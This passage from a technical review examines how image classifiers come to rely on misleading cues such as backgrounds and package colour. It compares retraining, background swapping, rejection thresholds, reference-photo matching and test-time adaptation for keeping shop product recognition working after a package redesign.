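The embedding does not change, so it must already have contained the information needed to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing ordinary networks on images of birds on plain grey backgrounds.

| Share of training birds on the matching background | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
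|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The training data for the network in the last row included no birds on the wrong background. When the background was removed, the network recognised birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had features for the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. The same remedy would work in the earlier two-feature example. Refitting the classifier on photographs in which colour is uninformative would reduce the colour weight to zero.

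The bird networks had an advantage, however, because they were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit in one half and a harder picture in the other. Even when the digit predicted the label perfectly, a new final layer could recover the harder cue if the harder picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing. When it showed a car or a truck, recovery was good only if the digit predicted the wrong label in at least 1% of the training pictures.

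Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found that refitting only the last layer was similarly limited. In a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial shortcuts, refitting the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the entire network gave 71.3%. With a pretrained network and photographs of birds, the difference was much smaller (95.7% against 98.2%).

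A network that relies on misleading cues has often learned the core feature too but gives it too little weight, especially if it started from broad pretraining. Most shops would also start from a pretrained network, but its embeddings may contain less information about the small print on a shampoo label than about birds.

Refitting can also limit the accuracy lost when networks learn to ignore backgrounds. MIXED-RAND training, which uses objects on random backgrounds, made networks considerably less accurate on ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues instead refitted the last layer on equal numbers of ordinary and random-background pictures, which improved accuracy on random backgrounds and reduced it only slightly on ordinary photographs.

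### Swapping the backgrounds

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both need photographs that show products against backgrounds other than their usual ones. If every picture of a product comes from the same shelf, the dataset has no such photographs of it. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) create them artificially.

1. A small network divides each photograph into a 16 × 16 grid and predicts which patches contain the object. It uses a strict threshold when cutting out the object, to leave the background behind, and a different one when extracting the background, to leave out every trace of the object.
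2. A generative network fills the hole that the object left in the background.
3. The program rotates, resizes and shifts the object, then pastes it onto a filled-in background from another photograph. The classifier trains on the results.

Leaving aside the rotation and resizing, the new picture is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x_i + (1-m) \odot b_j$$

where $x_i$ is the photograph of the object, $b_j$ is the new background, and the mask $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The new picture keeps the label $y_i$.

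The method doesn't require labels for the type of background in each photograph. It picks a class at random and takes the new background from a photograph in that class. In Waterbirds, 95% of land bird photographs and 5% of water bird photographs have land backgrounds, so half of the new backgrounds show land, whichever bird is in the foreground.

For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours labelling patches in 287 pictures to train the first network. Roder and Schweighofer then trained classifiers on the full dataset and on a version without the two small groups. They also tested a 2021 method by Chang and colleagues that creates altered training images from exact outlines of every object. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

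| Method | Some exceptions in training | No exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

If every bird in the data appears against its usual background, there is no way to build a balanced set from that data for refitting the last layer. The embedding may still describe the bird well, but nothing in the data would make the last layer rely on the bird rather than the background.

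Waterbirds is a favourable test for background swapping because its test pictures are also made by putting cut-out birds on new backgrounds. The researchers also used computer-generated pictures of vehicles, in which each type of vehicle has different surroundings in training and testing. Worst-group accuracy on these was 9.5% with ordinary training and 87.2% with background swapping. Background swapping also had the highest worst-group accuracy of the trained methods on four of six versions of Spawrious, the artificial dog pictures. On one of the easier versions, it made no real difference (88.9%, against 89.1% for ordinary training).

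The quality of the new background matters little. Filling the hole with the photograph's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points. Poor outlines do more harm. When the training labels marked only patches entirely inside the bird, parts of birds stayed in the backgrounds and accuracy dropped sharply. This could be a problem on a crowded shelf, where the background of one bottle is mostly other bottles.

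### Removing one cue can expose another

Photographs usually contain several misleading cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) describes cases in which reducing a model's reliance on one cue made it more vulnerable to another. Alavi gives a simple mathematical account of how this can happen.

If several cues are independent for each product, a cue that points to the right label in a share $p$ of the training photographs adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, its strength, to the score for the label it points to. In an invented example, the product's name is right 90% of the time, the package colour 95% and the shelf 80%, which gives strengths of 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right label and subtracts the others, so a positive total means a correct answer.

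| Photograph | All three cues | Shelf made uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Old package, usual shelf | 6.53 | 5.14 |
| Old package, unfamiliar place | 3.75 | 5.14 |
| New colour, usual shelf | 0.65 | −0.74 |
| New colour, unfamiliar place | −2.13 | −0.74 |

Before the change, the name and the shelf together outweigh the misleading colour. Once the shelf no longer counts, the classifier mislabels the redesigned package in its usual place. The colour's weight in this model has not changed, but the name alone is not enough to outweigh it.

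Alavi reproduced the effect with birds on two kinds of background, some with a watermark. In training, both cues usually indicated the correct class. Making the background uninformative lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Making the watermark uninformative lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. The loss was much larger in a network that classified cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. After training removed four of them, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures in which only the other four were misleading.

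In Alavi's model, however, worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more cues. On the bird photographs, it rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when training removed the background cue, and to 98.2% when it removed both cues. Training also doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because the core feature only has to outweigh those that remain.

These replies are less reassuring for a shop, because redesigned packages on their usual shelf, the group that does worse in the table, are probably far more common than redesigned packages in strange places. The experiments also come from a single author, who used AI tools to draft the proofs and run the tests, so an independent replication would be useful. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, describes the effects of their interaction as still unknown.

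### Does special training beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven datasets. Each dataset contains images from several sources, such as camera traps at different locations, and they always held one source back for testing. They trained 45,900 networks in total, giving every method the same kind of network, the same random alterations of the training images and 20 attempts at finding good settings.

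When the researchers chose the settings using photographs from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best alternative 67.2%, and group DRO 65.5%. They also tried two other ways of choosing the settings, but no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point under any of the three.

Group DRO gained nearly 28 points on Waterbirds, where the test set contains the same four groups as the training set in different proportions, so giving more weight to the rare groups prepares the network for the test. A camera trap at a new location belongs to no training group, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

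Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared a method called invariant risk minimisation with ordinary training on a dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label differs from one source to the next. The result depended on which images they used to choose the settings. When they used images from the test source, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only the training sources, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%.

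The special methods may also have a drawback that cancels their benefit. Many of them add a penalty to the ordinary loss, and *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that this raises the training error enough to lower accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

Newer comparisons give a mixed picture. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in three papers.

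| | Sagawa and colleagues | Roder and Schweighofer | Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 82.2% | 86.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | – | 90.7% | 92.2% |

Group DRO's advantage shrank from 28 points to 7 in one of the 2026 papers and to 12 in the other. One likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training based on average validation accuracy, rather than accuracy for each group. Last-layer retraining held up better, with gains of 16 and 18 points.

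On other data, even these methods can do worse than ordinary training. In the hardest version of the dog pictures, each breed has two typical backgrounds that change in testing. Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy there of 51.3% for ordinary training, 47.1% for group DRO and 39.1% for last-layer retraining.

Baseline scores vary between papers. For the hard version in which each breed has one main background, ordinary training scored 71.7% in Roder and Schweighofer's tests but 55.1% in Alavi's, a larger difference than many of the gains reported for new methods. Both papers also promote a method of their own, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers rarely compare their methods with similar ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's warning therefore still applies. The gains are convincing when someone knows the misleading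 cue and has or can make pictures that contradict it. There is little evidence that special training helps with changes nobody anticipated.

### Changing the package itself

A future package design usually belongs to no group in the training data, so it cannot be the worst group that group DRO optimizes for. Last-layer retraining can use photographs of the new design, but only once they exist.

Background swapping leaves the package unchanged. The term $m \odot x_i$ keeps the old design in every new picture, so a green label still predicts mint shampoo whatever the background. As the shelf example shows, the swap could even increase errors after a redesign.

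A more direct approach is to alter the object's own colours and textures during training. Geirhos and colleagues did this for texture by repainting ImageNet in the styles of paintings. Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in unusual forms such as drawings and sculptures, to compare networks trained this way. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 23.8% right. Training on ordinary and repainted photographs together raised this to 27.6%, and refitting only the last layer on them raised it to 27.2%. Both networks were about 1.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gain is small, and a repainted photograph differs from its original in more ways than a redesigned bottle usually does.

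Random colour changes have weaker support. Roder and Schweighofer combined them with two techniques that blend training photographs, and worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9% on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. This doesn't show that colour changes alone are harmful, because the researchers applied all three alterations together and tested a change of background.

Alavi had more success with exact edits. The four shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures were a colour tint, a border, a corner patch and a faint pattern. When Alavi varied all four at random in the training pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 70.9%, close to the maximum of about 73% achievable from the animals alone. But Alavi had added these features and could change them without altering the animal, while a shop would have to guess which parts of a package a designer will change.

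Alavi also tested a system that looks for misleading cues automatically. It compares the pictures a classifier gets wrong with those it gets right, proposes a difference that might explain the errors, and uses an image editor to change it. The system often found the right cue, but its edits were unreliable. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the type of background. On CelebA, where the cue is part of the person's appearance instead of the surroundings, worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% for ordinary training. The system also needs classification errors to find a cue, and label colour may not have caused any before a redesign.

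An edit can also change the correct label. If an editor turns the mint shampoo's green label white, the result may look like coconut shampoo while the training label still says "mint". Alavi's model gives a limit for the share $\delta$ of such bad edits. If the core feature is right in a share $p$ of photographs and one remaining shortcut is right in a share $\rho$, every group is still classified correctly only if

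$$\delta < \frac{p - \rho}{2p - 1}$$

With the invented figures of 90% for the name and 80% for the shelf, the limit is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. Real networks can be more sensitive. When the watermark was still informative, bad edits in 5% of the bird pictures reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

The safest edits would therefore change a package's colours and leave its name legible. They would still have a drawback, because colour is a useful cue until the package is redesigned. For example, if two flavours differ only in colour, random recolouring removes the only cue that distinguishes them.

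## How can an operator detect and repair failures on a new design?

Suppose a shop's cameras reliably recognise a mint shampoo until the maker changes its label from green to white. The new bottles look a lot like the coconut shampoo. A closed-set classifier has to match them to a product on its list, so the shop may not notice the change unless the system also has a rule for withholding an answer. The operator then has to make the system recognise the new bottle, ideally without retraining it.

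### Two rules for refusing to answer

One rule accepts a predicted class only if its softmax probability is above a threshold. Huo et al. (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, count this among the simplest methods because it needs no extra training data or changes to the network. They treat it as a baseline because a network can stay overconfident on unfamiliar images. A classifier that relied on label colour could easily be overconfident about the white mint bottle.

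The other rule uses distance between embeddings. Let $z$ be the embedding of the photograph and $c_i$ the stored embedding of product $i$, both scaled to length one. The system computes

$$s_i = c_i^\top z, \qquad s_{\max} = \max_i s_i$$

and outputs the best-matching product only if $s_{\max}$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. These similarities don't have to add up to one, so a bottle that resembles nothing in the collection can get a low score for every product.

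The stored embedding can be a class average or a single photograph. *ReMaD* (2026) warns that comparing each new image with individual stored examples can require a lot of computation for large datasets, but the amount looks manageable for a shop. In Kargın (2026), *Which Dwarf Is This?*, a search through about 1,700 photographs took 0.2 milliseconds on one processor thread. If the time grows in proportion, searching 400,000 catalogue pictures would take about 50 milliseconds.

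Someone still has to choose the threshold $\tau$. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026), which identifies people by their veins, leaves some known people out of the stored collection and treats them as strangers. It can then pick a threshold that keeps false acceptances below a chosen limit. A shop could do the same with products, but past redesigns would make a better test. For each redesign, the operator would keep only the old reference photograph and check how the new package scores against it and against other products.

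### How often do unfamiliar objects get through?

Kargın's test used 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in the Polish city of Wrocław, many of which belong to series in a single style. Kargın tested each photograph twice, once with other pictures of its statue in the collection and once with all of them removed, so that the statue was unknown to the system. Kargın set the threshold to accept 90% of the photographs whose statue was in the collection. The table shows how many of the unknown statues the system accepted at that threshold.

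| Network | Right statue ranked first, when known | Unknown statues accepted, by best similarity | Unknown statues accepted, by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 94.4% | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 38.3% | 19.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 91.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 67.4% | 59.1% |

The *margin* is the best similarity minus the second-best statue's similarity. It worked better for all four networks, probably because an unknown statue often resembles several known ones about equally. The 90% includes known statues that the system accepted under the wrong name, so these figures don't measure how accurate the accepted answers are.

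Results for other detectors are hard to compare with these. Hein and colleagues' softmax threshold accepted 78% of the house numbers when it accepted 95% of the familiar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested whether a distance-based detector would reject 6 to 9. When the detector accepted 95% of the familiar digits, it also accepted 44% of the unfamiliar ones. The images, networks and settings differ between the two tests, so the numbers don't establish that distance beats softmax. The digit result does show that a distance threshold can miss many unfamiliar objects, and the statue results show how much a detector's performance depends on the network.

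A threshold also gives reviewers false alarms to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show the white mint bottle, and the DINOv3 rates for best similarity apply. The system would flag about 16 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980. A reviewer would then have 114 photographs to check, about one in seven of which would show the new package. Photographs of the new package should resemble each other, so grouping the flagged images by similarity might let the reviewer handle those photographs together.

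Screening out poor photographs cannot replace this check. Nieminen (2026), in *Identification and Management of Difficult Samples in a Large Product Dataset*, added detectors for visually difficult images to shelf-recognition software from Scandit. Removing these images raised accuracy moderately but also discarded many correct answers, and Nieminen concludes that difficulty is not an effective measure of confidence. A sharp, well-lit photograph of the white mint bottle would pass such a screen and could still get the wrong label.

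### Recognition by nearest reference photograph

Detecting a failure is more useful if the operator can fix it quickly. Srivastava (2024), in *RetailKLIP*, notes that ordinary classifiers must be retrained before they can recognise new products. The paper's alternative stores one reference photograph per product and gives each new image the label of the reference with the closest embedding, so the operator can add a product by adding a photograph.

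This works only if the embeddings separate similar packages. Srivastava started with the image encoder of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and trained it further on more than a million images of 6,500 retail products. Some products had up to 4,000 images and many had fewer than ten, so the training procedure sampled the rare ones more often.

The training used a loss called ArcFace, which makes the task harder by adding a fixed angle to the angle between an image's embedding and the direction of its correct class. For example, if an image lies 40° from its own class and 60° from a rival, adding 30° makes the correct class count as 70° away. The rival then counts as closer, so the network has to keep improving. This draws images of the same product closer together and moves different products further apart.

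The table compares the result with three methods that needed training on each test collection. All three used ResNeXt, an older type of network.

| Method | CAPG-GP | Grozi-120 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, all layers trained | 84.1% | 60.4% |
| ResNeXt, all layers trained, two refinements | 92.2% | 72.3% |
| ResNeXt, only a linear layer trained | 87.6% | 76.2% |
| RetailKLIP, one reference photograph | 88.6% | 82.8% |

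Grozi-120 is closer to the task of matching shelves to a catalogue, because its reference pictures look like studio shots and its test pictures come from real settings, but it has only 120 products. RetailKLIP also started from a different pretrained network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from using nearest references.

RetailKLIP scored 87.7% on RP2K's shop-shelf pictures. Peng and colleagues' ResNet-34 scored 95.2%, but it was trained on RP2K's own pictures. RetailKLIP made about two and a half times as many errors, but it needed only one picture per product. Srivastava did not test it on redesigned packages or test whether it could reject unknown ones.

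In *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap*, Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin (2026) used a harder test for a later system from Walmart. They matched 5,043 shelf photographs to catalogue pictures of 2,155 products. Their best model ranked the right product first 80.7% of the time, averaged over 43 equally weighted product categories. When they removed all the test products from the training data, this average fell only to 80.2%.

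That half-point difference is good evidence that a matching system can handle products it never trained on, but those products had catalogue pictures to match against. If the catalogue still shows the green mint label, it has no suitable picture to match with the white bottle. Zhang and colleagues also found missing and mislabelled pictures in the catalogue, so a shop can't assume the supplier's data will be up to date.

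### Adding the white bottle

The table follows a photograph of the white mint bottle through such a system. The similarities are invented.

| Reference photograph | Similarity to the white mint bottle |
|---|---|
| Mint shampoo, old green label | 0.62 |
| Coconut shampoo, white label | 0.71 |
| Mint shampoo, new white label, once someone adds it | 0.93 |

At first only the upper two references exist, and the system labels the bottle "coconut". With a threshold of 0.75, it instead rejects the match and sends the photograph to a person, who recognises the new design and adds a reference. The best match for the next white mint bottle then scores 0.93, and the system labels it correctly without any change to the network.

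The old reference should stay as long as green bottles remain on the shelves. The system can recognise both designs because it compares a photograph with each reference separately. It might not recognise both if it used a class average instead.

A margin rule that required a lead of only 0.05 would have accepted the wrong label here, because coconut leads mint by 0.09. The margin catches photographs that match two products about equally, but a redesign can weaken the correct match so much that the wrong product scores clearly higher. Requiring both a minimum similarity and a minimum margin is safer, although it sends more photographs to the reviewer.

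One new photograph may not be enough. In a stricter test, Kargın removed every reference picture taken by the same photographer as the image being identified. DINOv2 was right 60.4% of the time when one reference picture of the statue remained, and 92.2% when six or more remained. Statues with many pictures may also be easier to recognise, so the extra references probably explain only part of the gap. Still, it makes sense to photograph the new bottle from several angles and in different light. Imperfect pictures are also worth keeping, since removing difficult reference images lowered accuracy in Nieminen's experiments.

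Staff can collect these pictures without typing in labels. Zhang and colleagues collected part of their training data with an app that scans a product's barcode and photographs the product at the same time. The same method would work for a redesigned package if the barcode stays the same or the shop's database already lists the new one.

### What a new photograph cannot fix

Adding a reference can cause errors on other products. Suppose the maker gives its rosemary shampoo the same white design, but nobody has added a photograph of it yet. The new rosemary bottle might score 0.60 against its own old reference and 0.90 against the new mint one. The system would then label it as mint, and neither rule would catch the mistake, because the top score is above the 0.75 threshold and leads the other by 0.30. Before the mint update, the system might have sent the same bottle to a person. An operator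 should update a whole product range together.

Even with references for every bottle, products with nearly identical designs remain hard to tell apart. If a mint bottle scores 0.93 against its own reference and 0.92 against rosemary's, a little glare can reverse the order. Raising the threshold would not help, because both matches are strong.

Training on difficult comparisons helps to some extent. For a shelf photograph $q$, a catalogue picture $p$ of the same product and a picture $n$ of another product, with each letter standing for the embedding, Zhang and colleagues minimised

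$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert q-p\rVert^2 - \lVert q-n\rVert^2 + \alpha\big)$$

The loss is zero once the wrong product is farther from the photograph than the right one by the margin $\alpha$. If the photograph shows shampoo and the wrong product is a bag of crisps, the loss soon reaches zero and the network learns nothing more from that comparison. When the researchers instead chose the wrong product from the 50 most similar ones, average accuracy rose from 74.8% to 80.7%.

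Accuracy still varied widely between categories, from 98% for frozen meals to 61% for pain relievers and 52% for motor oil. For pain relievers and motor oil, the right product was among the first five results in more than 85% of cases, which suggests that many errors were confusions between similar packages. If two packages differ only in a few words or a number, the system may need a closer photograph or the barcode.

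Shelf position can supply some of the missing information. When Kargın simulated a phone user standing 25 metres from a statue and gave nearby statues a higher score, DINOv2's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.7%. Considering only the ten statues nearest the correct one gave 96.2%, so raising the scores of nearby statues worked better than excluding distant ones. In a shop, the same method could favour mint when a white bottle stands in mint's usual place, although bottles, unlike the statues, get moved by customers.

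### Can the model update itself?

Adding references takes human effort. *Test-time adaptation* is meant to avoid that work by updating a model from the unlabelled images it receives in use. Many of these methods adjust the network to make its predictions more confident, or recalculate the averages it uses to normalise its internal values. Continual learning, by contrast, used labelled photographs from each new period.

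*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) introduces STAD, a method for adapting to gradual change. STAD updates only the network's final layer, where each class $k$ has a prototype $w_k$, a typical direction for that class's embeddings. For each new batch of images, STAD does the following:

1. It starts from the previous prototypes and assumes that they have moved only a little.
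2. It estimates how likely each image is to belong to each class. For an embedding $h$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{\pi_k\, e^{\kappa\, w_k^\top h}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, e^{\kappa\, w_j^\top h}}$$

3. It moves each prototype towards the images that probably belong to its class, then classifies the batch with the new prototypes.

Here $\pi_k$ is the estimated share of class $k$ in the batch, and $\kappa$ controls how tightly images cluster around their prototype. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 because each depends on the other.

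One test used EVIS, a collection of 57,600 pictures from Google image search. The pictures show ten categories of electronic products and vehicles whose designs changed over the years. The models were trained on pictures from 2009 to 2011 and tested on pictures from 2012 to 2020. The table gives the accuracy of STAD and some of the methods it was compared with.

| Method | Part of the model it updates | Classes mixed | Pictures sorted by class |
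|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 56.59% | 56.59% |
| Batch normalisation | feature extractor | 45.72% | 14.48% |
| CoTTA | feature extractor | 46.13% | 14.71% |
| T3A | final layer | 57.63% | 57.32% |
| LAME | final layer | 56.67% | 69.37% |
| STAD | final layer | 56.67% | 62.08% |

When the classes were mixed, STAD improved accuracy by 0.08 points, far less than the variation between training runs. Methods that changed the feature extractor, the part of the network that computes embeddings, greatly reduced accuracy. When pictures arrived sorted by class, their accuracy fell to about 14%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. These methods rely on the statistics of the current batch, which are misleading if nearly all the pictures in it show laptops.

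STAD gained 5.5 points on the sorted pictures. This is weak evidence that it had learned the new designs, because both tests used the same designs. The gain came from the order of the pictures, which made neighbouring images a clue to the right class. STAD might benefit in the same way with a camera moving along a shelf, where identical bottles usually stand together, but products reach a checkout in a more mixed order.

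Adaptation did much better on other changes. On small photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, average accuracy rose from 73.5% without adaptation to 88.2% with CoTTA and 77.0% with STAD. STAD improved accuracy on yearbook portraits from 81.3% to 85.5%. An operator might therefore consider adaptation for a deteriorating camera, but the EVIS results give little reason to rely on it for redesigned products.

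A sudden redesign could even make it harmful. The white mint bottle, for example, has a similarity of 0.62 to the mint prototype and 0.71 to the coconut prototype. If the two products are equally common and $\kappa = 10$ (another invented value), the formula gives the bottle a 71% probability of being coconut. The coconut prototype then moves towards the white mint bottle, which makes the same mistake more likely for the next one. Methods that reward confidence can also reinforce the error, by turning an uncertain "coconut" prediction into a confident one.

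*BayesTTA* (2025), which adapts models that link images and text, describes the same risk. It argues that confidence estimates become less reliable as images drift over time, so a method that treats its own predictions as labels accumulates errors. The paper proposes a different way to track gradual change, but a label switched overnight from green to white is an abrupt change. One photograph labelled by a person supplies the missing fact that the white bottle is mint.

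### Testing before release

An operator would rather choose a robust model in advance than repair a weak one. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to predict which models will do best under a distribution shift without using any images from the new conditions. Their score compares a model's output probabilities $f(x)$ on two kinds of image pair:

$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert f(x_a)-f(x_b)\rVert^2 \text{ over pairs from the same class}}{\text{average of } \lVert f(x_c)-f(x_d)\rVert^2 \text{ over pairs from different classes}}$$

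If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the score is 0.75. A high score means the outputs vary much more between classes than within them. For ordinary photographs, the researchers first adjusted each model's confidence on separate images, then used 2,000 pairs of each kind from ImageNet. The calculation took about 12 seconds per model.

They scored 27 ImageNet models this way and compared the ranking with the models' accuracy on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The rank correlation was 0.940, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.902 for a ranking by ordinary ImageNet accuracy. With 27 models and no ties, these correlations correspond to typical errors of about 2.7 and 3.4 places. The improvement is modest, and the 95% confidence interval for STAMP's correlation, 0.870 to 0.972, includes 0.902.

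STAMP added some information, since its partial correlation with Dollar Street accuracy was 0.804 after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. But it predicted the ranking less well for low-income homes (0.777) than for high-income homes (0.873), and objects in low-income homes tend to differ most from the usual training pictures.

An operator also can't tell from a good ranking which product will fail. Suppose model A gets 90% of a shop's photographs right and model B gets 85%. STAMP might correctly rank A higher, yet A could mislabel every white mint bottle while B recognises them all. The score averages over many classes and uses no picture of the new package. Mahbub and Biswas describe it as a ranking signal and caution against using it to explain individual failures.

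To check a particular redesign, the operator needs the new package. If the maker sends a sample before the launch, staff can photograph it from several angles and run the pictures through the system with only the old references. If the similarities were 0.62 to mint and 0.71 to coconut, staff would see the problem before the first white bottle reached the shelf, and they could then use the same photographs as the new references.
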